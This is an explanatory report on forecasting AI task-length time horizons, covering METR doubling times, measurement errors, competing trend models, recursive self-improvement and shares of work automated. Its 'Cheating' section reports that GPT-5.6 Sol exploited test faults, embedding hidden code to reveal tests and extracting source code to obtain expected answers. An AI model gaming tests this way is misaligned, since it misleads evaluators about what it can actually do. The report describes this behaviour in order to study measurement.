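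METR never ran the three oldest systems on the new tasks, so for the long series it combined their old horizon measurements with new ones for later systems. The doubling time was almost unchanged at 196.5 days, but growth was slower before 2023 and faster after it, because GPT-4 has a shorter horizon on the new tasks and recent systems have longer ones. METR found that the straight line fitted slightly less well.

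In the 32 months between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, there were 5.7 doublings as measured on the old tasks and 6.5 on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, so neither set gives the "true" pace.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from public software projects, is a more extreme case. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days on it, half the 143 days on their own tasks. Its task lengths are guesses about how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. For fixes in the shortest category, the guesses come to about 4 minutes, but contractors who tried four of them took 33 minutes on average. Weak systems complete little except the easy fixes, so the low guesses shortened their horizons and made the trend line steeper without any change in what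 the systems could do. GPT-4's horizon was one-seventh as long as on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly longer.

The estimated rate also depends on which systems count as frontier. METR fits the line only to systems whose horizon beat all earlier ones, and just 11 of the systems in the new-task column qualified. METR doesn't measure every release, and as of September 2026 it listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If METR skips a record-setting system, recent progress looks slower until it measures a later one.

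Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, refitted the new-task series with systems released up to April 2026 and found a doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. This is close to METR's 131 days, but the two estimates aren't independent because both use METR's measurements. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026), whose author also worked on the original METR paper, reports faster growth, about sixfold over the preceding nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. It also warns that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

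For a target a few doublings away, a doubling time of about 130 days is the most defensible single estimate. The 196-day trend gives too much weight to systems that could manage only seconds of work. The 89-day figure rests on fewer than two years of releases, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for it.

### Errors that grow with the newest systems

An error can shift the estimated level without changing the estimated pace only if it affects all systems equally. Several errors in METR's data mostly affect the newest systems, so they change the estimated pace too.

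The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was of this type. The penalty that flattened METR's success curves lowered the 50% horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones. According to METR (2026), the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. The January doubling times predate the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if the error had built up evenly over two years, correcting it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 92 days, which hardly changes forecasts.

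Errors in task length could matter more. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or longer have human timings. The rest rely on estimates, and METR found that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The tasks rated longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of systems that can complete them. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the leading systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. Recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and older ones by less.

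A few tasks can also have a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The system had done very well on a handful of public tasks about optimizing machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

Suppose the newest horizons should be 40% shorter. If older horizons needed the same cut, the work-year date in the 89-day column would be two months later. If the cut needed had grown from nothing to 40% over two years, the true doubling time would be about 97 days, and the date would be four and a half months later. Even the larger delay is small compared with the 26 months between the dates in the first and last columns of that table.

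### Cheating

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision about how to score cheating mattered more than any of these corrections. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, Sol extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

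METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

If Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR reported in June 2026, and horizons double every 129 days, a forecaster would expect a one-month horizon in November 2027. Starting from 71 hours, the expected date is December 2026. On the third reading, Sol had already passed one month.

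The lowest figure may be too low, since an AI that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The highest certainly overstates the AI's ability to do the work. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, based partly on other benchmark results and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge a single system, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, Sol can't also be evidence that the trend continued. If cheating becomes more common and METR keeps counting it as failure, measured progress will be slower than the actual growth in ability.

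### Other kinds of work

Everything so far concerns software and AI research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, computer use and video. Many of these publish only an overall score. For those, METR assumed that success rates fall as steeply with task length as they do on its own tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. The results are much rougher than METR's own measurements.

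In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to a little over 200 minutes and doubled every 2 to 6 months. On a benchmark built from a high-school mathematics contest, the doubling time was about 3 months, near the fast end. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of this group.

Tasks in which an AI operates a web browser or a desktop had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but they doubled at a similar rate. By the waiting-time formula, that gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at 4 months each. METR also puts computer use about two years behind. For OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better mouse-control software might therefore close part of the gap quickly.

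Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with the length of drive it could manage doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, it would take five and a half years to manage drives ten times as long, compared with ten months for AI to manage problems ten times as long in the mathematics contest. Applying the pace measured on software work to other work can therefore make a forecast badly wrong, even if the starting level is right.

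METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon for video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Because the link between length and difficulty is so weak, a horizon would come almost entirely from extending the curve past the data.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample probably overrepresents domains where AI improves quickly. People tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to acquire, and developers can easily train on tasks that are cheap to run and score. The benchmarks also barely touch management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The domains where AI improves slowly will determine when it can do most kinds of work.

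There is less reason to worry that progress is slower on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks by how many complications of real work they contained, such as limited resources or unclear feedback. AI systems did worse on the messier half, but from January 2023 to May 2025 their success rate on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. However, none of the tasks was as messy as, say, writing a good research paper.

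### METR's range for a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much their date for a one-month horizon depended on the data and methods. For each source of error, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitting the line and recording the new date each time. In separate tests, they resampled the tasks, runs and systems, changed the weighting and curve-fitting settings, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the observed spread in the times people took.

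The central date was mid-2029. The paper's discussion gives an 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030, a year narrower than the range in its introduction. Both ranges are narrow because few of the altered data sets gave a doubling time much longer than 8 months. Switching to the 2024–2025 trend had a far larger effect, putting half of the dates in late 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that version because it used only seven systems.

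They said that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which the exercise left out. The two-year range therefore shows only how well the data determine the line, and a forecast should have a wider range.

The central date also depends on starting from the fitted line. The best system at the time, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, which was above the line. Starting from o3 with the same doubling time of 207 days puts a one-month horizon at the end of 2028, about half a year earlier. A forecaster who thinks o3 measured high by chance should start from the line, while one who thinks progress had sped up should start from o3 and probably use a shorter doubling time as well.

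### Crossing dates from a later fit

Malo and colleagues wanted to know whether companies will use AI to build software they now buy. To estimate how soon AI might manage larger projects, they fitted one line to frontier systems since 2023 and another to those since 2019, for both 50% and 80% horizons. They then recorded when each line reaches a workday, a work week, a work month and a work year.

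The cells below that name a month contain their dates. The vaguer entries come from applying the waiting-time formula to those dates.

| Task length | 50%, since 2023 | 50%, since 2019 | 80%, since 2023 | 80%, since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday (8 hours) | early 2026 | autumn 2026 | early 2027 | early 2028 |
| Work week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
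| Work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | November 2028 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | late 2028 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | August 2032 |

The trend since 2019 already looks too slow. It reaches a time horizon of one workday in autumn 2026, but Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours that February. The uncertainty interval for that measurement does, however, extend down to 5.3 hours. The trend since 2023 has been more accurate. If the press figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is right, that system was about three months ahead of the 2023 trend. This comparison is only approximate because the figure comes from METR's enlarged task set.

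Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date when AI reaches a one-work-month horizon by 12 months on the faster line and 21 months on the slower one. If 80% horizons were always one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, the delays would be about 10 and 13 months. The delays are longer because Malo and colleagues fit the two horizons separately. On the slower line, the dates imply a doubling every 5.8 months at 50% and every 6.7 months at 80%, so the gap between the two horizons widens over time.

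### What the intervals leave out

To get an interval, Malo and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of systems from their list, refitted the line to each sample and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting dates. For tasks one work month long at 50% reliability, the faster line gave an interval of April 2027 to February 2028. The slower line's date, November 2028, is nine months after that interval ends. The interval depends on the assumption that 2023 is the right year to start, which matters more than anything the resampling measures.

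The procedure also treats each system's horizon as exact, although METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. It doesn't account for the chance that a different set of tasks would give a different slope, as happened in January 2026, or for errors in the human times. Moss also took human times as known in his own analysis, and he said that his intervals left out this source of error and that the omission could be serious.

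METR's interval of 107 to 161 days has the opposite gap, because it comes from resampling tasks and runs while keeping the systems fixed. The two intervals are about equally wide. If the two sources of error are independent, an interval that covers both would be about 1.4 times as wide, or very roughly 92 to 168 days. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, AI would then reach a horizon of one work month in 11 to 21 months if the pace doesn't change.

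Malo and colleagues also followed METR's practice of dropping systems with horizons above 16 hours. This excluded the highest reading in the series, 17.4 hours for a system released in April 2026. Their faster line implies only 10 or 11 hours for that month, so including the system would have made the estimated pace slightly faster.

### An earlier trend tested on later systems

Malo and colleagues also fitted a line to the 50% horizons of frontier systems released in 2023 and 2024 and compared its predictions with the eight frontier systems that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median system's horizon was 3.6 times the predicted length.

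A factor of 3.6 is almost two doublings. At the rate between GPT-4 and o1, about six months per doubling, that put the old trend line's predictions nearly a year too late. A forecaster using it at the end of 2024 would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to arrive around the start of 2027.

Eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than eight independent misses would be, because all the systems faced the same tasks, and a peculiarity of those tasks would affect them all. A system also counts as frontier only if it sets a record, so once one system is far above the line, the next frontier system must exceed that level. The older line was also based on few systems. Still, an error this large is hard to explain by noise alone, and the later starts in METR's own table also suggest more than noise. Most likely, the pace increased around the end of 2024, which a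 fit with a single doubling time could not have anticipated.

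## What happens when progress speeds up or slows down

The waiting-time formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before it. If the first takes D months, the wait for n doublings is:

W = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

A system's time horizon must double eight times to grow from 8 hours to 2,048 hours, about a work year. If every doubling takes 4 months, the wait is 32 months. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is about 23 months; if each takes 10% more, it is about 46. The table gives the wait in months for this target and three others.

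| Task length | Doublings | 10% less time each | Steady | 10% more time each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 2 | 7.6 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 128 hours | 4 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| 2,048 hours (about a work year) | 8 | 23 | 32 | 46 |
| 32,768 hours (about 16 work years) | 12 | 29 | 48 | 86 |

The dates predicted under the three assumptions differ by less than a month after two doublings, but by almost five years after twelve. A forecaster can therefore ignore changes in pace when predicting how soon AI will manage week-long tasks, but not when predicting how soon it will manage year-long projects.

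A stricter reliability threshold pushes forecasts back further if progress is slowing down than if it is speeding up, so people who expect a slowdown have more reason to argue about reliability. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, and requiring 99% adds 7.7 on the logistic curve. At a steady 4 months per doubling, the delay is 9 months for 80% and 31 months for 99%. When the extra doublings come after the eight in the example, the delays are about 4 and 10 months if doublings keep getting shorter, but 21 months and almost eight years if they keep getting longer.

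One year of data can hardly show which case applies. After 12 months, the horizon in the example would be 84 hours if doubling times shrink, 64 hours if they stay constant and 54 hours if they lengthen. METR's intervals for recent systems extend at least a factor of 1.8 in each direction, so these three results would be hard to distinguish. After 24 months, the horizons would be about 3,300, 512 and 244 hours. Those are easy to distinguish in principle, but they are far longer than the tasks METR can use to measure them.

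### An infinite horizon at a finite date

In the shrinking case, the total waiting time stays below D / (1 − r), however many doublings one adds. Here that limit is 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. The horizon would be about 37 work years after 30 months, about 15,000 work years after 36 months, and infinite at 40 months.

The date when the time horizon reaches infinity depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches infinity in 40 months. If each takes only 5% less, it takes 80 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date. If a system can manage only 8-second tasks today, its horizon would reach infinity in the same time, given the same doubling times.

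The formula can't hold until the horizon becomes infinite. After 36 months, the next doubling would take 12 days, much less time than developers have needed to train and release a new system. An infinite horizon makes more sense as a description of the success curve, which would stay at or above 50% however long the task would take a human. Kwa and colleagues stress that this wouldn't make the AI arbitrarily capable. It might finish a ten-year engineering project yet be unable to do anything that human engineers couldn't do in ten years.

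A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligent system would be finite, so its horizon might go from 10 years to 100 to 1,000 but would never be infinite. The AI Futures Project replied that steady exponentials are more common, but that a faster-than-exponential curve suits this particular trend if it is to reach artificial general intelligence. Whether the horizon is 100 years or infinite makes little difference to the share of work AI can do, because hardly any human tasks take that long. The share depends more on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last before it gets that long.

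METR's *Time horizon limitations* notes that none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a manager, so it is unclear whether an AI with a 3-year horizon could do a 3-year project with ordinary supervision or with none.

### Why doublings might get shorter

One argument that progress will accelerate is that long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for medium ones. To get from one-minute tasks to one-week tasks, an AI has to learn to plan, keep track of its work and notice its own mistakes. An AI that can do all this for a month may need few new skills to do it for two.

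A simple example shows how that could make the horizon infinite. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake an hour and catches 90% of them, so an uncaught mistake happens every 10 hours on average. At 95%, the average would be 20 hours, and at 97.5% it would be 40. If the share it catches rose by one percentage point a month, the first doubling would take 5 months, the second would take 2.5, and after 10 months the agent would catch every mistake. But if each month removed the same fraction of the remaining uncaught mistakes, the doubling time would stay constant and the horizon would always be finite. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can reach 100% or only get closer to it.

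The measurements so far give this argument little support. If long tasks required few new skills, their difficulty for an AI would level off as they got longer. But in Nguyen and Fithian's refit of METR's data, difficulty stays nearly constant over only one range of task lengths, which ends at 30 minutes. The human times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates, so this is weak evidence about tasks that take weeks.

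The flat stretch also makes the recent speed-up harder to dismiss. Between GPT-4 and o1, horizons doubled about every six months, even though most of the gain fell in this easy range. From o1 to Opus 4.6, they doubled in less than four months, in the harder range. If Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale is right, growth in ability sped up by more than the doubling times suggest.

The other argument is that AI will speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of this research once the best systems had horizons of tens of hours, and thought this would shorten the time left to reach a one-month horizon. If the press figure for GPT-6 Astra's horizon, about a work week, is right, AI has reached the range of tens of hours.

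### The growth parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes both arguments. Its first major milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The model extends METR's trend to the horizon such a system would need. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, much like r in the example, determines how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Growth is exponential when the factor is 1, and doublings get easier when it is below 1 and harder when it is above 1.

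However, the model measures the difficulty of each doubling by the effective compute it requires, not by the months it takes. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it grows at a constant rate, a factor of 0.9 makes each doubling take less time than the last, as in the example. If its growth slows, doublings could get easier and still take as long. If AI speeds up research, doublings could take less and less time even at a factor of 1.

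The modelers prefer a factor below 1 because they expect AI to one day outperform humans at every task length, which means the trend must eventually go to infinity. That is reason to expect the curve to bend upward at some point, but not enough to predict when the bend will start or how sharp it will be.

Under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, switching from accelerating to exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about 4 months, brings the date forward to 2030. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, found that the factor could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he objects to a forecast that depends so much on this one number, because he thinks time horizons are too poorly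 defined to estimate it precisely.

The range is wide partly because the model may have to extend the trend a very long way. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an automated coder would need an 80%-reliability horizon of one month or 100 years. Going from 8 hours to 100 work years takes 14.6 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4 months, as in the example, reaching 100 work years takes 2.6 years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 4.9 years at a steady pace and 10 years if each is 10% longer.

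The required horizon is a guess that can change quickly. In early 2026, Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his median requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, according to the AI Futures Project's first quarterly update that year. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four months. He had also noted that switching to an exponential curve changes what he takes a given horizon to mean, so the requirement might have to change too. His date of 2034 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the growth factor.

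### titotal's critique and what changed

There had already been a similar dispute over the model behind *AI 2027*. With median settings, it predicted a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone, in January 2027 if horizons accelerated and in September 2028 if they didn't. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, argued that the model was too complicated and that several quite different stories would fit the same few data points if their parameters were set by hand. The blogger also pointed out that even the "exponential" version accelerated, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up research.

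The modelers agreed to explain that last point more clearly but defended the complexity because they wanted a best guess for every factor that mattered. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* puts the starting speed-up at 1.1 in the version that extended METR's trend, meaning that research already went 10% faster with AI than without it.

With its median settings, the AI Futures Model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the accelerating version of the old model did. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to weaker feedback from AI research, which the old model had overstated in two ways. It implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much systems short of a superhuman coder would speed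 up research, partly because of a bug. Three other changes each added about a year: slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing needs of experiments, and updated estimates, mostly of how horizons grow.

The revision kept the accelerating curve, and titotal's objection to setting it by hand still applies. Kokotajlo himself doubted that the faster pace since 2024 was the start of the predicted upturn. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones whose scores nobody expects to go to infinity. He thought a better explanation was that developers had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a system practices tasks and learns from its successes. They couldn't keep expanding it so fast once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected the pace to fall back toward the long-run average.

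As of early 2026, new systems had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the current doubling time to 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland revised his to 4.5 months. The continued fast trend is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but it isn't evidence that doubling times are still getting shorter.

### A forecast without accelerating horizons

Kwa built his simpler model partly to see what would be left without the growth factor. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and makes no use of time horizons. Better software and more compute let AI do a larger share f of the tasks in AI research, and people concentrate on the rest. If AI does its share so fast that it never causes delays, human labor goes further by a factor of:

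1 / (1 − f)

Kwa assumed that f, the share of work AI can do, was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which would make research 1.33 to 2 times as fast. At 99%, research would be 100 times as fast. The additional research then improves the software, which raises f again, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.

In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105%, so AI eventually does all the coding. In Kwa's model, the automated share, f, approaches 100% but never reaches it. Progress can still be rapid without horizons going to infinity. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is around 2032, and most of his simulations show research output growing 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

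Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and filled it with what he calls educated guesses, so the date itself deserves little weight. The sensitivity test is more useful. The date moved back most when ideas became harder to find at a faster rate, or when gains in capability produced less automation, but neither change alone moved the median to 2036 or later unless it was extreme. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That conclusion is too strong to draw from guessed inputs, especially since he also assumes rapid growth in compute until 2029.

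### Limits on compute, money and power

The long trend in time horizons coincided with exponential growth in compute. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, energy and recruitment as limits that could slow this growth. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. At that rate, compute would take about three years to double, compared with nine months now.

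Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to horizons. They assumed that a system's horizon depends on its effective compute and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute then hurts twice, once through training and once through research. Since horizons and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived a simple rule:

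growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time becomes twice as long.

To test part of this, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same training methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Lines with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. They estimate that doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%, though returns seemed to diminish slightly for the largest models.

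The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of future compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings needed to reach it fall in the slow years. If returns to compute diminish, and there are hints of this in the largest models, the delays grow. A one-week horizon, for instance, would come seven years late instead of two.

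The faster recent pace makes these delays look too long for the nearer milestones. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 129 days would take the horizon to roughly 500 hours by the beginning of 2028. The horizon would reach one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The rule still matters for year-long tasks and for high reliability, because many of those doublings would come after 2028.

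There are also reasons to doubt the rule itself. It relies on a constant pace from 2019 to 2025, so the speed-up since 2024 fits only if compute growth or the returns to it also rose. Kokotajlo attributes the speed-up to the expansion of reinforcement learning, which could have raised those returns. The calculation also assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But they deliberately excluded the possibility that AI researchers could improve software fast enough to make up for slower hardware. Kwa and colleagues expected more spending on algorithms to offset part, but not all, of a compute slowdown.

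### Does the curve already level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a curve that levels off fits METR's data about as well as one that keeps rising. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, was June 6, 2025. They concluded that a plateau might be near.

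An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best systems had horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, so the ceiling must have been about four hours. METR's newer tasks give somewhat longer horizons. They raised GPT-5's by 55%, and the same increase would put the ceiling at about six hours. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. The interval for that estimate extends down to 5.3 hours, so it doesn't quite rule out the curve by itself, but Claude Mythos Preview later measured at least 16 hours, which shows that this particular S-curve was wrong.

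This is partly because Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, being wrong by a factor of ten about GPT-2 adds almost nothing to the total error, and a handful of systems from 2025 determine the curve's shape. On this measure, the S-curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the two methods minimize different errors and they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

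The measured doubling time also got shorter in 2025 and early 2026. On an S-curve, it would lengthen from the start and would have doubled by the inflection point.

Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and its reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Growth in the base model peaked in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models arrived, and growth in reasoning was due to peak in June 2026. They proved that combined progress from a series of such technologies, each speeding up as the previous one slows, can look exponential until the last one levels off. On this view, the steady trend shows only that new breakthroughs have so far come soon enough to sustain it.

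This model stays close to METR's old trend until July 2026 and then falls below it. The old trend starts from GPT-5's original reading of 2 hours 17 minutes and doubles every 207 days, which gives about 7 hours for July 2026. Opus 4.6 was well past that five months earlier, so the model's forecast was too low even before its plateau was due to begin. The few readings since July are not enough to show whether growth is now slowing, because the best of them is a press figure that relies on estimated task lengths.

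METR rejected S-curves because tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling almost anywhere. For the same reason, the data can't rule out a higher and later ceiling. Ge and colleagues never claimed to have a reliable forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. They point out that a forecaster who extends the trend is betting on another improvement as large as the one from reasoning. Kwa is more optimistic about this. He lists several things developers have already found to scale up, from pretraining to letting models think for longer, and argues that one or two more could keep progress going.

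### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

If AI improves AI research, the resulting progress in AI may lead to still more progress. How much more depends on the size of the further improvement that each gain produces. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and that extra research makes AI a further 4% better. The next round adds 1.6%, and the total gain levels off at about 17%. Feedback of this strength speeds up progress, but the gains shrink with each round. If the 10% improvement led to a further 12% instead, the gains would grow with each round.

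*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to several connected loops. The strength of each loop depends on the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the one before it. In the example, the elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops aren't currently strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger.

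A second analysis from the autumn of 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), comes out closer to the borderline. Tadepalli asks whether software progress could keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to do a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans would hold up progress. At the same time, it would have to do each task with less and less compute, since a fixed supply of chips would have to cover more and more work.

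For each of these, Tadepalli calculated how many doublings progress yields each time cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration sustains itself only if both numbers are above 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (output per unit of compute) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability (easing of the human bottleneck) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The efficiency estimate is the ratio of two growth rates. The compute needed for a given task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The capability estimate uses METR's doubling time of 131 days but counts only 46% of the growth in time horizon as software progress, because the rest comes from more training compute.

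Both numbers were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it was the lower number in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. At the central estimate, acceleration would be slight, with 10% more cumulative research raising the growth rate by about 0.7% in the long run.

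Tadepalli's model covers only the compute needed to run AI researchers, not the compute for training and experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the main constraint. Including that compute would probably make self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach, so Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that today's feedback is too weak to produce it.

Earlier work examined what would happen after AI had fully automated its own research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software progress would first jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8, and gives about a 60% chance that it would then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration is less likely in the AI Futures Model. If better judgment about which experiments to run were the only source of improvement, each doubling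 of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the model's median case, and doublings would get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

Faster AI research need not mean equally fast progress in other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones because AI could get better at optimizing the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most paid tasks. If that happens, horizons on software tasks could keep doubling faster while the share of office work AI can do grows at its old pace.

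## From task length to a share of work, with a table of dates

To turn a time horizon into a share of work, a forecaster has to know how much of the work consists of tasks of each length. If an AI could do every task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones, the share of work it could do would be the fraction in tasks shorter than the horizon.

The broadest data on task lengths come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study that had workers grade AI output. Workers reported how long about 12,000 text-based examples of tasks from their own occupations would take. The median was 2.75 hours, with 10% of the examples taking half an hour or less and 90% taking 25 hours or less. The mean was 10.6 hours, almost four times the median, because a minority of the tasks would take days.

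Reading off shares between these percentiles requires a curve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of task length follows a bell curve, fits roughly. With a median of 2.75 hours, it matches the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles if the standard deviation of ln t is:

s = ln(25 / 0.5) / (2 × 1.28) = 1.53

Here 1.28 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 90th percentile. The fit slightly understates the long tasks, so its mean is 8.8 hours instead of 10.6.

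| Time horizon | Share of tasks that are shorter | Share of hours in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 1% |
| 2.4 hours | 46% | 5% |
| 12 hours | 83% | 29% |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 96% | 59% |
| 167 hours (a work month) | over 99% | 88% |

The rows for 12 hours and 2.4 hours can describe the same system, since a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of about 2.4 hours at 80%. On these assumptions, a forecaster could estimate the share of work the system can do at 83% or 5%, depending on the reliability threshold and whether she counts tasks or hours.

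A forecaster can also average the success rates over all tasks instead of using a threshold. For the same system, the average would be about 73% if all tasks are weighted equally and 36% if all hours of work are. An average suits work that people check, because a success on any task saves labor, while a threshold suits work that an employer wants to hand over completely. The tasks that meet an 80% threshold have an average success rate above 80%, because only the longest of them have a rate that low.

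### Counting tasks or counting hours

The share of hours is lower because long tasks contain most of the work. In a lognormal distribution, half of all hours are in tasks longer than the median length multiplied by e^(s²). For the survey's task lengths, that threshold is 2.75 hours times about 10, or roughly 28 hours. Fitting the curve to the survey's mean instead of its percentiles would raise it to 41 hours.

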